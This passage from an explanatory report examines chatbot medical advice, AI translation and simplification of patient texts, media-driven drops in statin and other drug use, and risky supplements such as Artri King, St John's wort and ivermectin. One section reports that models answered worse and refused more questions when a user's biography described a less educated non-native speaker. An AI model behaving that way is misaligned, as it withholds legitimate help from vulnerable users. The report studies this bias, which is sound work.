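Non-native English may have a similar effect. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, used an AI model to translate real Chinese requests into English at different levels of fluency, then sent 5,000 of the translations to 34 open models. They also scored several aspects of each translation's fluency from 1 to 4. Each extra point on one aspect was associated with an answer 0.04 to 0.14 points better on a five-point scale. The requests were for writing tasks such as summaries and emails, so the effect on medical advice could differ. Some of the less fluent requests may also have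 been vaguer, which could explain part of the difference.

### Tone and personal details

Doctors may also react to the way a patient writes, so a fair test of the models compares them with doctors. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote medical cases to change the patient's gender or make the language more emotional, colloquial or uncertain. Ten physicians and five models decided whether the patient should manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or referral.

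GPT-4o was right in 91.7% of the original cases, compared with 90.5% for the doctors. Its accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points when the language became more colourful. The rewriting may have made some patients sound more seriously ill, so the researchers did a second analysis of only the cases in which most doctors gave the same advice before and after. In those cases, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points on average across all the changes of gender and tone, while the doctors' accuracy hardly changed. A version of DeepSeek-R1 lost 14.2 points.

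Companies have since replaced these models, and an earlier study found errors in the opposite direction. In that 2025 study, also led by Abinitha Gourabathina, models recommended self-care 7% to 9% more often when messages contained changes such as typos, extra spaces or emotional language. In the 2026 study, the models tended to recommend unnecessary care, and the rewriting often increased this tendency. Together the studies suggest that writing style can change the advice, but they don't show that chatbots generally steer people who write poorly towards self-care.

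*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) tested the effect of a user's stated background, rather than of poor writing, by adding short user biographies to science and general-knowledge questions. Models did worse when the biography described someone with less education or weaker English. Claude 3 Opus refused about 11% of questions when the biography described a less educated non-native speaker, compared with 3.6% without a biography.

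These results come from older models, and current ones may not behave the same way. A patient who wants a simpler answer can ask for short words and an example without mentioning how much schooling they had.

### Plain-language explanations

Many people already use chatbots to understand what a doctor has told them. In a June survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 42% of chatbot users said they used them to learn more about a diagnosis and 39% to understand laboratory results. Pew also reports that nearly all users of chatbots for health found the information at least somewhat helpful, though people can find a wrong answer helpful.

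*CARE-Bench* cites a national assessment in which 36% of US adults had only basic or below basic health literacy. Hospital documents are often far too difficult for them. In a 2024 study, Jonah Zaretsky and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite 50 hospital discharge summaries, which lowered the average reading level from eleventh to about sixth grade. Doctors raised safety concerns in 18 of 100 reviews, mostly because the rewritten summary had left something out.

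Reading level is an imperfect measure of whether people understand a text. The usual formula, Flesch-Kincaid, uses only the average number of words per sentence and syllables per word. It rates "Call us if your stent clots" below first-grade level, although many adults do not know what a stent is. Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can explain the word when the patient asks.

In a trial published in 2025, Philipp Prucker and colleagues gave 200 people with cancer in Munich either their original CT scan report or a version simplified by an openly available AI model. Typical reading time fell from seven minutes to two, and patients found the simplified reports easier to understand. But doctors found factual errors in 6% of the simplified reports and omissions in 7%. The trial supports simplifying reports under medical supervision, but it did not show that patients can safely simplify their own reports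 at home with whatever chatbot they choose, or that clearer reports improve adherence.

Chatbots are also available when clinics are closed. PBS describes an assistant principal who sometimes works up to 70 hours a week and asks ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot whether a minor ailment justifies time off for an appointment. A cleaner who works nights and speaks only Spanish could benefit even more, if the chatbot correctly identifies serious ailments.

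### Chatbots as translators

The quality of machine translation also depends on the language. In 2024 Ryan Brewster and colleagues compared professional translations of children's discharge instructions with versions from ChatGPT and Google Translate. The software did about as well as the professionals in Spanish and Portuguese. In Haitian Creole, 33% of ChatGPT's translations and 23% of Google Translate's contained potentially serious errors, compared with 8% of the professional ones. Newer models may do better, but a hospital would need to check this before relying on them.

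Without a chatbot, many patients would have to rely on a relative to translate or go without translation. A mother can ask a chatbot about vaginal bleeding without having her teenage son translate. But she may not be able to tell whether the chatbot's translation is correct, and a doctor who does not read Haitian Creole cannot check it. A 2024 US health department rule therefore required health care providers to have a qualified human translator review machine translations of critical texts.

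Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, report that 78% of adults are open to AI translating for a patient. This includes 52% who want a human to make a final check and 26% who would let AI do it alone. Another 12% want AI to have no part in translation. The 78% measures openness to the idea, not how many people have used AI translation or would trust it with their own prescription.

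People with the least education and income were less open than others to all eight uses of AI in the survey. Among Hispanic adults, 24% would feel comfortable if their own doctor used AI for things like diagnosis and treatment, compared with 30% of all adults, according to Pasquini's *Appendix* (2026).

The 78% figure mostly reflects the views of people who do not need a translator. The interviews were only in English and Spanish, according to EMARKETER's *Consumers Want Healthcare Providers to Disclose AI Use* (2026), so someone who speaks only Vietnamese or Somali could not take part.

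## Can false information make people stop a medicine that works?

Bad publicity about a medicine can make some people stop taking it. After critical coverage of statins in Australia and Britain, more patients than expected stopped taking them, while use of comparison drugs did not change. The rise was small compared with the number of users, and it faded within months. But researchers mostly studied criticism in general, some of it accurate, so the effect of false claims alone is uncertain. None of the prescription studies tested whether immigrants or people with low health literacy react more strongly.

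### Need and concern

Patients cannot feel a statin working. Whether they keep taking it depends partly on how much they think they need it and how much they worry that it might harm them. Psychologists call this explanation the necessity-concerns framework. A video claiming that cholesterol is harmless would make patients think they need the statin less, and one claiming that statins destroy muscle would make them worry more. Either could lead them to stop on purpose.

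*Understanding Patients' Adherence-Related Beliefs about Medicines Prescribed for Long-Term Conditions* (Horne, Chapman and colleagues, 2013) combined 94 studies of 25,072 patients who had answered a standard questionnaire about their medicines. Patients who believed more strongly that they needed their treatment had 1.74 times the odds of taking it as prescribed, while those with stronger concerns about it had about half the odds.

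Most of these studies asked about beliefs and adherence at the same time, so they cannot show which came first. Someone who stops taking their tablets may decide afterwards that they never needed them. The link between beliefs and adherence also varies between studies. Among 414 Swedish statin users, those who felt a stronger need for the drug had better adherence, but concerns about it were not clearly linked to adherence. *Integrated Psychological–Behavioral Predictive Model Using Explainable Machine Learning*, a study of psychiatric medicines, found only a weak link between belief in the need for treatment and whether people took their tablets.

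Patients can also worry about a medicine and still take it. *Inflammatory Bowel Disease Care Barriers and Medication Beliefs* describes a survey of 172 patients, most of them Hispanic. Patients from racial and ethnic minorities had more concerns about their medicines than White non-Hispanic patients (17.2 against 13.9 points), but they also felt a greater need for them (19.2 against 17.3). Adherence did not differ significantly between the two groups. The greater need may have offset the concerns, but with only 36 White patients, the survey could have been too small to detect a real difference in adherence.

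These beliefs may also help explain why health literacy is only weakly linked to adherence in people with diabetes. Parmar and colleagues cite studies in which low literacy did not directly affect adherence but did influence what patients believed about their medicines.

### The nocebo effect

A person who expects a drug to cause harm may develop symptoms because of that expectation, which is called the nocebo effect. The symptoms are real even though the drug does not cause them. Suppose a woman reads that statins cause muscle pain and starts taking one the next day. She notices an ache in her legs that she would normally blame on gardening. Worry makes her pay more attention to the ache, which can make it feel worse. When she stops taking the statin, the ache fades, and she concludes that the drug caused it.

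The SAMSON trial in the United Kingdom tested that conclusion. Howard, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial*, recruited 60 people who had given up statins because of symptoms that began within two weeks of starting. Each received 12 bottles to use one per month in random order. Four contained a statin, four identical placebo tablets, and four were empty. Participants rated their symptoms daily on a phone app, from 0 (none) to 100 (the worst imaginable).

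The average symptom score was 8.0 in months without tablets, 15.4 on placebo and 16.3 on the statin. The placebo therefore added 7.4 points and the statin added 8.3. Dividing 7.4 by 8.3 gives a "nocebo ratio" of about 0.9, so around 90% of the extra symptoms on the statin also appeared on placebo. Relief after stopping did not identify the cause, because scores fell by more than half within three days on 50% of the occasions when people stopped the statin and on 60% of those when they stopped the placebo.

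The 90% figure is an average for a small group, so it would be wrong to tell an individual patient that 90% of their pain is nocebo. Howard and colleagues planned to calculate a ratio for each participant, but some people had almost no extra symptoms on the statin, which made their ratios meaningless. The trial also excluded people who had suffered dangerous side effects. Statins can cause severe muscle breakdown, though *Statin-related Muscle Toxicity* puts the rate at about two cases per million users a year.

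A larger British trial, StatinWISE, supports the main result. It enrolled 200 people who had stopped a statin, or were thinking of stopping, because of muscle symptoms. Their average symptom scores on the statin and on placebo differed by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

Neither trial tested whether news or social media had created the participants' expectations. Many SAMSON participants had already felt ill on several statins, which could have made them expect side effects. Better evidence on the role of publicity comes from New Zealand, where a manufacturer changed the formula of a thyroid drug. Matthews, Herrett and colleagues (2016) describe in *Impact of statin related media coverage on use of statins* how reports of side effects rose after media coverage, most of all for the symptoms mentioned on television. Some patients may have felt new symptoms, while others may have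 begun to blame the drug for symptoms they already had.

Half of the SAMSON participants were taking statins again six months after the trial, including ten who had stopped taking tablets during the trial because of intolerable symptoms. Seeing their own results may have persuaded them, but there was no comparison group, and people who volunteer for a year of this testing may be unusually willing to try statins again.

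### Statins after critical news

Many people stop taking statins regardless of news coverage. *Statin Therapy and Cardiovascular Prevention*, a 2026 review, reports that roughly 40% to 60% of patients stop within two years. To detect an effect of publicity, researchers therefore have to look for a rise above this rate, as three large studies have done.

| | Denmark | Australia | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
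| Publicity | 110 negative news stories from 1995 onwards | Two-part television programme, October 2013 | Debate after two BMJ articles, October 2013 to March 2014 |
| People studied | 674,900 new users aged 40 and over | 191,833 users, mainly older, poorer or disabled people | Users over 40 in a database covering about 7% of the population |
| Definition of stopping | No second purchase within six months | No purchase for about 105 days | No new prescription within 28 days of the last one running out |
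| Change in stopping | Odds 9% higher per negative story | 28.8% more people stopping at the peak | Odds 11% to 12% higher |
| Duration | Not measured | 18 weeks | Up to six months |

The percentages in the table are not comparable, because the Australian figure is for the worst week and the British figure is an average over a year.

In a Danish study, *Negative statin-related news stories decrease statin persistence and increase myocardial infarction*, Nielsen and Nordestgaard (2015) graded 1,931 news stories as negative, neutral or positive. They weighted each story by the share of the population it could reach, and counted those published in the six months after a person first collected a statin. Each negative story was associated with 9% higher odds of stopping the statin early (odds ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.12), and each positive story with 8% lower odds (odds ratio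 0.92).

An odds ratio of 1.09 is a small effect for one person, but it can matter in a large population. Suppose 10% of new users would stop anyway. The odds of stopping are then 10 to 90, or 0.111. Multiplying by 1.09 gives odds of 0.121, or a stopping rate of 10.8%. Among a million new users, about 8,000 more would stop.

The actual effect in Denmark was probably smaller, because few stories reached the whole country. Nielsen and Nordestgaard estimated that negative news accounted for 1.3% of early stopping. That would be about 1,200 of the 91,551 people who stopped early, assuming the news caused them to stop.

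Jerry Avorn of Harvard Medical School doubted that negative news stories about statins made people stop taking them. He pointed out to Reuters Health, in *Negative news about statins tied to people quitting the pills*, that the stories were also linked to more people stopping blood pressure drugs. The odds ratio for blood pressure drugs was 1.15, higher than for statins. Readers who lose faith in one heart medicine might lose faith in another, or something else may have made people stop both drugs in periods when negative news was common. The stories weren't linked to stopping insulin, possibly because people with diabetes quickly feel the lack of it, or because too few people stopped it for a small effect to show.

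The Danish patients who stopped taking statins early went on to have 26% more heart attacks than similar patients who continued. Some of this difference may come from other habits, since people who take their tablets reliably may also smoke less or exercise more. Those who stopped early also died somewhat more often in traffic accidents, which statins cannot prevent, though that difference could be due to chance.

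The Australian study provides stronger evidence of cause because the publicity came suddenly. In October 2013 the science programme *Catalyst* questioned whether high cholesterol causes heart disease and suggested that doctors had exaggerated the benefits of statins. About 1.5 million people watched each part. In *The crux of the matter*, Schaffer, Buckley and colleagues (2015) found that the number of people stopping statins rose that week, then gradually returned to normal. They estimated that 28,784 more Australians stopped than expected. Use of stomach-acid drugs, which similar patients take, did not change.

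Pharmacies also supplied 2.6% fewer statins each week, and supply was still down eight months later. The drop was 6.0% among people who took no other heart or diabetes medicines and 1.9% among those who took diabetes medicines. This fits the necessity-concerns framework, since someone already being treated for diabetes may feel a greater need for protection.

In Britain, the debate over statins began with two articles in The BMJ. Both said that about a fifth of statin users suffer side effects. The writers withdrew that figure in May 2014 because the research behind it did not support it, but by then most national news outlets had covered the argument. Matthews and colleagues compared monthly prescriptions before and after the coverage. To check for coincidence, they also looked at prescriptions for glaucoma drugs, which did not change, and repeated the analysis as if the debate had happened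 a year earlier, which showed no effect.

The odds of stopping rose by 23% among people who had taken statins for over a year, compared with 10% among other users. Patients whose doctors had recently found them to be at high risk were no less likely to start a statin than before the debate. But doctors recorded fewer of these risk assessments afterwards, so fewer people may have discussed statins with their doctor.

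Matthews and colleagues estimated that 218,971 more people than expected stopped taking the medicine across the United Kingdom. They projected that this would lead to at least 2,173 extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events over ten years if two thirds restarted within a year, and 6,372 if nobody did.

The timing and the comparison drugs make publicity the most likely cause of the rises in Australia and Britain. But prescription records do not show who saw the coverage, or whether the patient or the doctor decided to stop. A survey by Australia's National Heart Foundation provides some of this missing information. Among patients on cholesterol medicines who had watched *Catalyst*, 11% said they had stopped taking the medicines and another 12% said they had stopped and restarted.

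### Acetaminophen and leucovorin

The most recent test of this kind began on 22 September 2025, when President Trump and senior officials at a White House briefing linked acetaminophen (Tylenol) in pregnancy to autism and promoted leucovorin, a form of folate, as a treatment for autism. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was more careful in its notice that day, writing that "a causal relationship has not been established" (quoted in *Paracetamol in pregnancy*). A systematic review in The Lancet later found no link between acetaminophen in pregnancy and autism, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tylenol Pregnancy Study Contradicts Trump Claims on Autism* (2026). A Danish study described in CIDRAP's *Tylenol during pregnancy not tied to increased risk of autism in children* also found no link.

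Jeremy Faust and Michael Barnett compared US hospital and clinic records after the briefing with the numbers expected from earlier trends. Among pregnant women in emergency departments, acetaminophen orders were 10% below the expected level up to 7 December, according to Brown University's *White House autism briefing linked to swift shifts in prescribing patterns* (2026). Orders were lowest in the third week, at 20% below the expected level. HealthDay's *Reduction in acetaminophen orders in ED after White House briefing* (2026) gives the absolute fall as 22.5 orders per 1,000 visits, which is about 2,000 fewer orders in 88,857 visits. Orders for women who were not pregnant did not change significantly.

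That contrast is good evidence that the briefing caused the fall, because a general shortage of acetaminophen would have affected both groups. But the study covers hospital orders, and most people buy the drug without a prescription. The Pulse of NH's *Acetaminophen use dropped among pregnant women in ERs* reports that orders had moved back towards normal by early December. Part of that recovery may be seasonal, because the model did not adjust for the usual rise in late autumn, according to epocrates.

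The records also cannot show whether a woman with a fever refused the drug or her doctor did not offer it. Barnett thinks doctors either changed their own minds or gave in to pressure from patients. The researchers did not measure what happened to the women. Psychiatric News' *Trump spoke about autism. Doctors apparently listened* lists possible harms, including untreated fever, which can endanger the fetus, and a switch to painkillers that increase bleeding.

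By contrast, new leucovorin prescriptions for children aged 5 to 17 were 71% above the expected level, and 72% of them went to children with an autism diagnosis. The starting level was low, so this amounted to 17.5 extra prescriptions per 100,000 visits.

A separate study in *Pediatrics* found a much larger rise, from 385 weekly prescriptions for children aged ten and under in February 2025 to 5,575 after the briefing, according to CIDRAP's *White House autism announcement triggers surge in online searches for leucovorin, Tylenol*. Different baselines probably explain part of the gap, because leucovorin had already received some media attention in February, while Faust and Barnett measured only the rise above the existing trend. In March 2026 the FDA approved leucovorin for a rare folate disorder that can resemble autism, but not for autism.

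A president's false or unsupported claim can therefore change prescriptions within weeks. This is weaker evidence about the effect of an ordinary TikTok video, which reaches fewer people and gets less news coverage. It is also weaker evidence about whether patients will stop a tablet they have agreed to take every day for years, because it concerns single doses of acetaminophen in emergency departments.

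### Posts, the pill and antidepressants

Research on social media relies mostly on self-reports. Alharbi (2026) surveyed 742 social media users in early 2024 for *Influence of Social Media on Medication-Related Decision-Making Among Adults in Saudi Arabia*. About 17% said they had at least sometimes stopped a prescribed drug because of what they saw on social media. But Alharbi recruited participants through social media, and about half took no regular medicine.

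In a survey of 501 adults in Jordan, 38.7% said they had made a health decision based on posts about medicines (Abdullah, Gharaibeh and colleagues, 2026, *Medication-Related Information on Social Media*). The question gave buying a product and trying a new medicine as examples, so the figure does not measure how many people stopped taking a medicine.

Such surveys cannot establish that a post caused anyone to stop taking a medicine. A man whose blood pressure tablets make him dizzy may give them up, then search for other people's experiences and find a video that supports his decision. If a researcher asks him a year later, he may sincerely name the video as the reason. *Utilization of statins and LDL-cholesterol target attainment in Turkish patients* has a similar weakness. It attributes patients' giving up statins more to the media than to side effects, but its data come from a single point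 in time, so it could not compare stopping before and after the coverage.

Research on contraception has mostly examined the videos themselves. Ilori, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Side effects and cessation of the oral contraceptive pill on TikTok*, analysed 307 popular videos and found that 79% mentioned side effects. A video can mention side effects accurately, and the researchers did not follow viewers to see who stopped taking the pill. *Post Birth Control Syndrome Narratives on TikTok* cites an experiment in which viewers who considered a TikTok creator trustworthy or expert were more likely to say they intended to use the less effective contraception that the creator promoted. But people often do not act on their intentions, and women also stop the pill because of side effects they have had themselves.

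For antidepressants, the best evidence concerns official warnings. In 2003 and 2004 the FDA warned that these drugs could increase suicidal thoughts and behaviour in young people, and the news media covered the warnings heavily. Christine Lu and colleagues reported in 2014 that in the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use among US adolescents was 31% below the expected level. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs rose by 22%, although critics dispute whether these are a good measure of suicide attempts. The study measured overall use, so it does not show how many patients stopped taking antidepressants and how many never started.

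It would be hard to tell whether false posts about antidepressants make women stop taking them during pregnancy. *Patterns of antidepressant prescribing around pregnancy*, an analysis of UK records, found that stopping during pregnancy is common. Some women stop for good reasons after discussing the risks with a doctor, so a researcher would need to know what each woman had heard and who had advised her.

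### Accurate warnings have similar effects

An accurate warning can also make people stop a useful drug. In October 1995 British regulators warned that certain newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of blood clots. The warning fairly summarized the evidence then available, but the increase was from about one woman in 7,000 to two in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues cite an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year.

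In the Australian data, the number of people stopping statins also rose after a March 2012 news story linked the drugs to diabetes and dementia. It peaked at 29.0% above normal, almost the same as after *Catalyst*. The dementia claim had little support, but the diabetes risk is real. HealthDay's *Negative news on statins tied to dropped prescriptions* cites a review in which 4.9% of people on statins developed diabetes over four years, compared with 4.5% of those on placebo.

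That difference amounts to one extra case of diabetes for every 250 people treated. Schaffer and colleagues cite an estimate that treating 40 people without heart disease for five years prevents one heart attack, stroke or similar event. The two figures come from different groups of patients, but someone who hears only about the diabetes risk, which is real, and not about the benefit could make a poor decision.

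The Danish researchers graded news stories about statins by tone and did not check them for accuracy, so their "negative" stories could have included accurate, false and misleading claims. "Statins slightly raise the risk of diabetes" is accurate. "Statins give one user in five diabetes" would be false. "Statins cause diabetes, so stop taking them" is misleading because it leaves out the size of the risk and the benefit of the drug. Nordestgaard told HealthDay that the negative stories often described side effects without mentioning benefits.

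Some people who stopped may also have made a reasonable choice. Schaffer and colleagues note that Australian doctors prescribe statins to some low-risk patients, who have less to gain from them. A patient who stops after learning the true size of the benefit has not been misled, but would still count as having stopped in all three statin studies.

### What is known about migrants and literacy

Of the three statin studies, only the Danish one reports results by ethnic background. Among new users, 13% of those of Danish descent stopped early, compared with 22% of the rest. After adjustment for education, illness and other factors, people of non-Danish descent had 1.67 times the odds of stopping early. This difference was far larger than the one associated with a negative story.

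Nielsen and Nordestgaard did not test whether bad news affected the two groups differently, so misinformation may have nothing to do with the gap. They suggest poorer integration as one explanation. Cost is a less likely explanation than it would be in the United States, because Denmark subsidises prescriptions and caps what each patient pays per year. Trouble understanding the doctor, or collecting medicines during long stays abroad, could also have contributed.

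The researchers also counted only stories in Danish media. A Turkish speaker in Copenhagen who watched Turkish television could have missed most of those stories and seen others that the study left out. Any effect of news in other languages would not show up in these results.

Education was not associated with early stopping in Denmark, but it is a poor measure of health literacy. The Jordanian survey measured how confident people were in finding and judging health information online. On a scale from 8 to 40, people who scored ten points higher had about 36% lower odds of having acted on posts about medicines. However, people with more education were more likely to trust such posts. Participants rated their own skills, and 38% had a degree in a health-related subject, so the results may not apply to people who struggle to read a medicine label.

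## What do people take instead, and how does it interfere with prescribed drugs?

Some substitutes for prescribed medicine are harmless, such as honey for an adult's cough. Others contain hidden drugs, make prescribed drugs less effective, damage the liver or replace effective treatment. Podcasts and social media help explain the demand for a few substitutes, including ivermectin for cancer. Cost, habit and leftover tablets better explain why people take antibiotics without a prescription. In a Texas survey, Hispanic patients had done so only slightly more often than other patients.

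| Problem for the prescriber | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden drugs | Artri King, a joint supplement | The patient takes a steroid without knowing it, then stops suddenly |
| Interactions | St John's wort, liquorice | A prescribed drug stops working, or its side effects get worse |
| Toxicity | High doses of vitamin A, ivermectin made for cattle | Liver damage, confusion, seizures |
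| Delayed treatment | Ivermectin in place of cancer treatment | The cancer spreads |
| Antibiotic resistance | Leftover amoxicillin for a cold | A later infection is harder to treat |

One product can cause several of these problems. Ivermectin, for example, can poison a patient, strengthen sedatives and delay chemotherapy.

### Artri King and its hidden steroid

Artri King belongs to a family of joint supplements with names such as Artri Ajo King and Ortiga Mas Ajo Rey, which suggest garlic ("ajo") and nettle ("ortiga"). In April 2022 the FDA (2022) warned that its laboratory had found three unlisted drugs in some of them: dexamethasone, a powerful steroid; diclofenac, an anti-inflammatory painkiller; and methocarbamol, a muscle relaxant. It had also received reports of liver damage and death among people taking Artri King. Such reports cannot prove that the product caused the harm, but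 diclofenac can in rare cases cause liver failure.

The tablets may well relieve pain, because dexamethasone and diclofenac both reduce inflammation. A woman who tells her sister that they helped her knees is probably right, but the label contains false information that neither sister can detect.

The dexamethasone in the tablets makes them dangerous to stop. Dexamethasone is a steroid that acts like cortisol, a hormone that maintains blood pressure and blood sugar and helps the body cope with illness. The adrenal glands make cortisol in response to ACTH, a hormone from the pituitary gland. When someone takes dexamethasone, the brain detects plenty of steroid and the pituitary releases less ACTH. With less ACTH, the adrenal glands gradually shrink and make very little cortisol, a condition called adrenal suppression.

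While the patient keeps taking the tablets, dexamethasone largely substitutes for cortisol. If she stops suddenly, perhaps because she has heard about the FDA's warning, she will have neither the drug nor enough cortisol of her own, and her adrenal glands may need months to recover. She may feel weak, dizzy and sick. An infection or an operation could then cause an adrenal crisis, in which blood pressure falls dangerously low. The FDA therefore urged people taking these products to talk to a health professional immediately about how to stop safely.

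The signs can look contradictory. A patient may have a round face, high blood sugar and thin bones, which all suggest too much steroid, but almost no cortisol in her blood. The usual cortisol test does not detect dexamethasone.

*Endocrinologic Abnormalities Observed Among Total Joint Arthroplasty Patients Using “Artri King”* (Culler, Mayfield and colleagues, 2024) describes 13 people who had been taking these supplements before a planned joint replacement at a public hospital in Los Angeles County. All were Hispanic. Nine had low cortisol, including a man who had taken the supplement for only a month. Cortisol normally falls during the day and the researchers took blood after clinic appointments, so timing might explain some of the mildly low results, but it could not explain levels below 1 microgram per decilitre in five patients, when the hospital's cut-off was 6.7.

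A healthy body makes extra cortisol to cope with surgery. These nine patients might not be able to, so hormone specialists recommended giving them extra steroids, called stress doses, during and after their operations. Culler and colleagues had no comparison group and did not report how many patients they screened, so their results cannot show how common the problem is.

Doctors usually wean patients off steroids by lowering a known dose in steps, but nobody knows how much dexamethasone is in these tablets. The FDA warns that the ingredients may vary between lots. *A Case of Iatrogenic Cushing's Syndrome* (Dunn, Amaya and Green, 2023) describes a patient whose doctors instead gave her hydrocortisone, a manufactured form of cortisol, in roughly the amount the body normally makes, and planned to reduce the dose from there.

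Not every patient needs to come off steroids gradually. *Artri King-induced Hypothalamic-pituitary-adrenal Axis Disruption* (Berg, Dao and colleagues, 2023) describes three patients. According to a later case report, *Iatrogenic Cushing's Syndrome from a Joint Health Supplement*, two of them came off steroids gradually, and the third stopped at once because he had taken the supplement only briefly. Some patients suffer lasting harm, such as the 52-year-old man in *Iatrogenic Cushing's Syndrome and the Hidden Ingredient of Artri King* (Ataallah and Al Tameemi, 2026), who broke bones and needed a wheelchair.

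Hidden drugs also make prescribed treatment appear to fail. One of Berg and colleagues' patients had poorly controlled diabetes, and steroids raise blood sugar. A doctor who didn't know about the tablets might suspect that such a patient was skipping his metformin, or might add a second drug, which could make his blood sugar fall too low once he stopped taking the steroid. Diclofenac can raise blood pressure and increases the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin. A pharmacist checking for interactions will miss both problems if the label lists only plants.

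A steroid in a supplement can confuse doctors for months. *Exogenous Cushing Syndrome Caused by a “Herbal” Supplement* describes a 49-year-old woman who gained 150 pounds in a year. Her doctors had already found that her adrenal glands were not working properly. They blamed an earlier course of steroids and prescribed hydrocortisone. She sometimes missed doses but felt no different, probably because she was also getting a steroid from a joint supplement from Mexico.

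The case reports give more detail about where people bought the supplements than why. All 13 patients in Los Angeles had bought them outside the United States. Other patients reported buying them at swap meets, at local markets and on eBay, and Amazon and Walmart sold them before the FDA sent warning letters in October 2022. Sellers promoted them for arthritis, osteoporosis and bone cancer, so advertising is a documented part of the cause. Nobody recorded whether the patients had seen a post on social media or heard about the tablets from a relative. The supplements' Spanish names and the case reports suggest that many buyers speak Spanish, but no sales figures by language confirm this.

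The trade continued after the warnings, and Culler and colleagues report that manufacturers renamed many of the products. In September 2025, FDA identified the same three drugs in a supplement sold on Etsy (*REUMA KING may be harmful due to hidden drug ingredients*). FDA warned about another product in March 2026 (*Artri Ajo Rey and Artri Ajo King may be harmful*).

### Two plants that change how medicines work

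A correctly labelled herbal product can also interfere with prescribed drugs. St John's wort, which people take for low mood, makes the body remove many other drugs faster. Its ingredient hyperforin switches on a sensor in the cells of the liver and gut. The cells then make more of an enzyme called CYP3A4, which breaks down many medicines, and more of a protein that pumps drugs back into the gut. Less of each dose then reaches the bloodstream. The effect builds up over a week or two, so a patient may not connect it with the herb.

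In 2000 Stephen Piscitelli and colleagues found that St John's wort reduced exposure to indinavir, an HIV drug, by an average of 57% in eight healthy volunteers. The same year, Frank Ruschitzka and colleagues described two heart transplant patients who took the herb. Their levels of ciclosporin, which prevents rejection, fell too low, and their bodies began to reject the new hearts. St John's wort can also make the contraceptive pill less reliable.

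Stopping the herb can cause the opposite problem. Suppose a doctor finds that a patient's usual dose of warfarin has become too weak and raises it, without knowing that the patient takes St John's wort. If the patient then runs out of the herb and doesn't buy more, the extra enzyme disappears over about two weeks, and the higher dose of warfarin may cause bleeding.

Liquorice can undo a blood pressure drug's effect without changing the amount of drug in the blood. The hormone aldosterone makes the kidneys keep salt. Cortisol could have the same effect, but an enzyme in the kidney normally inactivates it first. The body converts glycyrrhizin, the sweet substance in liquorice root, into a compound that blocks this enzyme. Cortisol then makes the kidneys retain salt and water and lose potassium, and blood pressure rises. Many patients with high blood pressure also take diuretics that lower potassium,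 and the two losses together can disturb the heart's rhythm.

In a Swedish trial published in 2024, Peder af Geijerstam and colleagues gave 28 healthy adults liquorice containing 100 milligrams of glycyrrhizic acid a day. After two weeks, their systolic blood pressure was on average 3.1 points higher than after a control period. This rise is small, but the dose was low, and an older patient with heart disease who drinks strong liquorice tea every day could be at greater risk.

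Chinese herbal formulas often include liquorice root, and people in Egypt drink it as a cold infusion, so some immigrants may take it out of custom. But these experiments did not examine why people use either plant, and they cannot show how often immigrants combine either one with prescribed drugs.

### Vitamin A during the Texas measles outbreak

Claims about vitamin A and measles are hard to correct because they are partly true. *Measles resurgence in Texas* reports that the World Health Organization recommends vitamin A for all children with measles because it reduces illness and deaths, especially among malnourished children. The standard treatment is one large dose on each of two days. Vitamin A does not prevent measles, and well-nourished children may gain little from it. McGill University cites studies in Japan and England that found no benefit, and an Italian study in which vitamin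 A did not reduce deaths.

The body excretes surplus vitamin C in urine but stores vitamin A in the liver. A child given high doses of vitamin A every day for weeks can therefore develop liver damage, even if each spoonful seems harmless. Vitamin A also adds to the toxicity of isotretinoin, a closely related acne drug.

The measles outbreak centred on West Texas caused 762 cases and two deaths between January and August 2025. At Covenant Children's Hospital in Lubbock, routine tests found abnormal liver function in several patients. Lara Johnson, a doctor there, considered this a probable sign of too much vitamin A, Mukherjee reported for CNN in *Some measles patients in West Texas show signs of vitamin A toxicity*.

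No one knows how many children were affected. *Characteristics of Patients Hospitalized with Measles During an Outbreak* (Wang, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the records of 54 patients from the first two months. One had hepatitis, but measles itself can cause that. Hospitals had no standard way of recording what patients had taken at home. Thirteen of the children received vitamin A in hospital, and a doctor who doesn't know what a child has already taken may add to an overdose.

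Official statements probably contributed to the demand. Health Secretary Kennedy praised vitamin A and cod liver oil in interviews in early March 2025. But Wang and colleagues do not report what parents had heard or from whom. They also do not give the patients' language or country of birth, although the outbreak began in a county with many Low German-speaking Mennonites whose families came from Mexico.

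### Ivermectin for COVID-19

Doctors prescribe ivermectin for parasitic worms, and it is generally safe at the approved doses. Before the pandemic, US pharmacies dispensed about 3,600 prescriptions a week, according to CDC's *Rapid Increase in Ivermectin Prescriptions and Reports of Severe Illness* (2021). They dispensed 39,000 in the week ending 8 January 2021 and more than 88,000 in the week ending 13 August, about 24 times the pre-pandemic level. Large trials later found that ivermectin did not help patients with COVID-19. In one of them, the TOGETHER trial in Brazil (2022), it did not significantly reduce hospital admissions among 1,358 patients.

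These figures leave out veterinary products, which can be far more concentrated than human tablets. One adult drank injectable ivermectin made for cattle and spent nine days in hospital with confusion, hallucinations and tremors. By July 2021 poison centres were receiving five times as many calls about ivermectin as before the pandemic. The drug may also strengthen the effect of sedatives such as benzodiazepines, so a patient who takes diazepam for anxiety could become dangerously drowsy.

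Online publicity probably drove some of the demand. The January peak came a month after Pierre Kory, a US doctor, praised the drug at a Senate hearing, and a video of the hearing spread widely. But the CDC counted prescriptions and did not ask patients or doctors for their reasons.

Some immigrants may have heard about ivermectin from a government. By June 2020 as many as eight Latin American countries, including Mexico, Peru and Honduras, were distributing it in COVID-19 kits, according to *COVID-19 and a Tale of Three Drugs*. An immigrant whose mother had received one of these kits would have had reason to trust the drug, because a government had supplied it. Nobody has measured how many immigrants took ivermectin on advice from home.

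### Ivermectin for cancer

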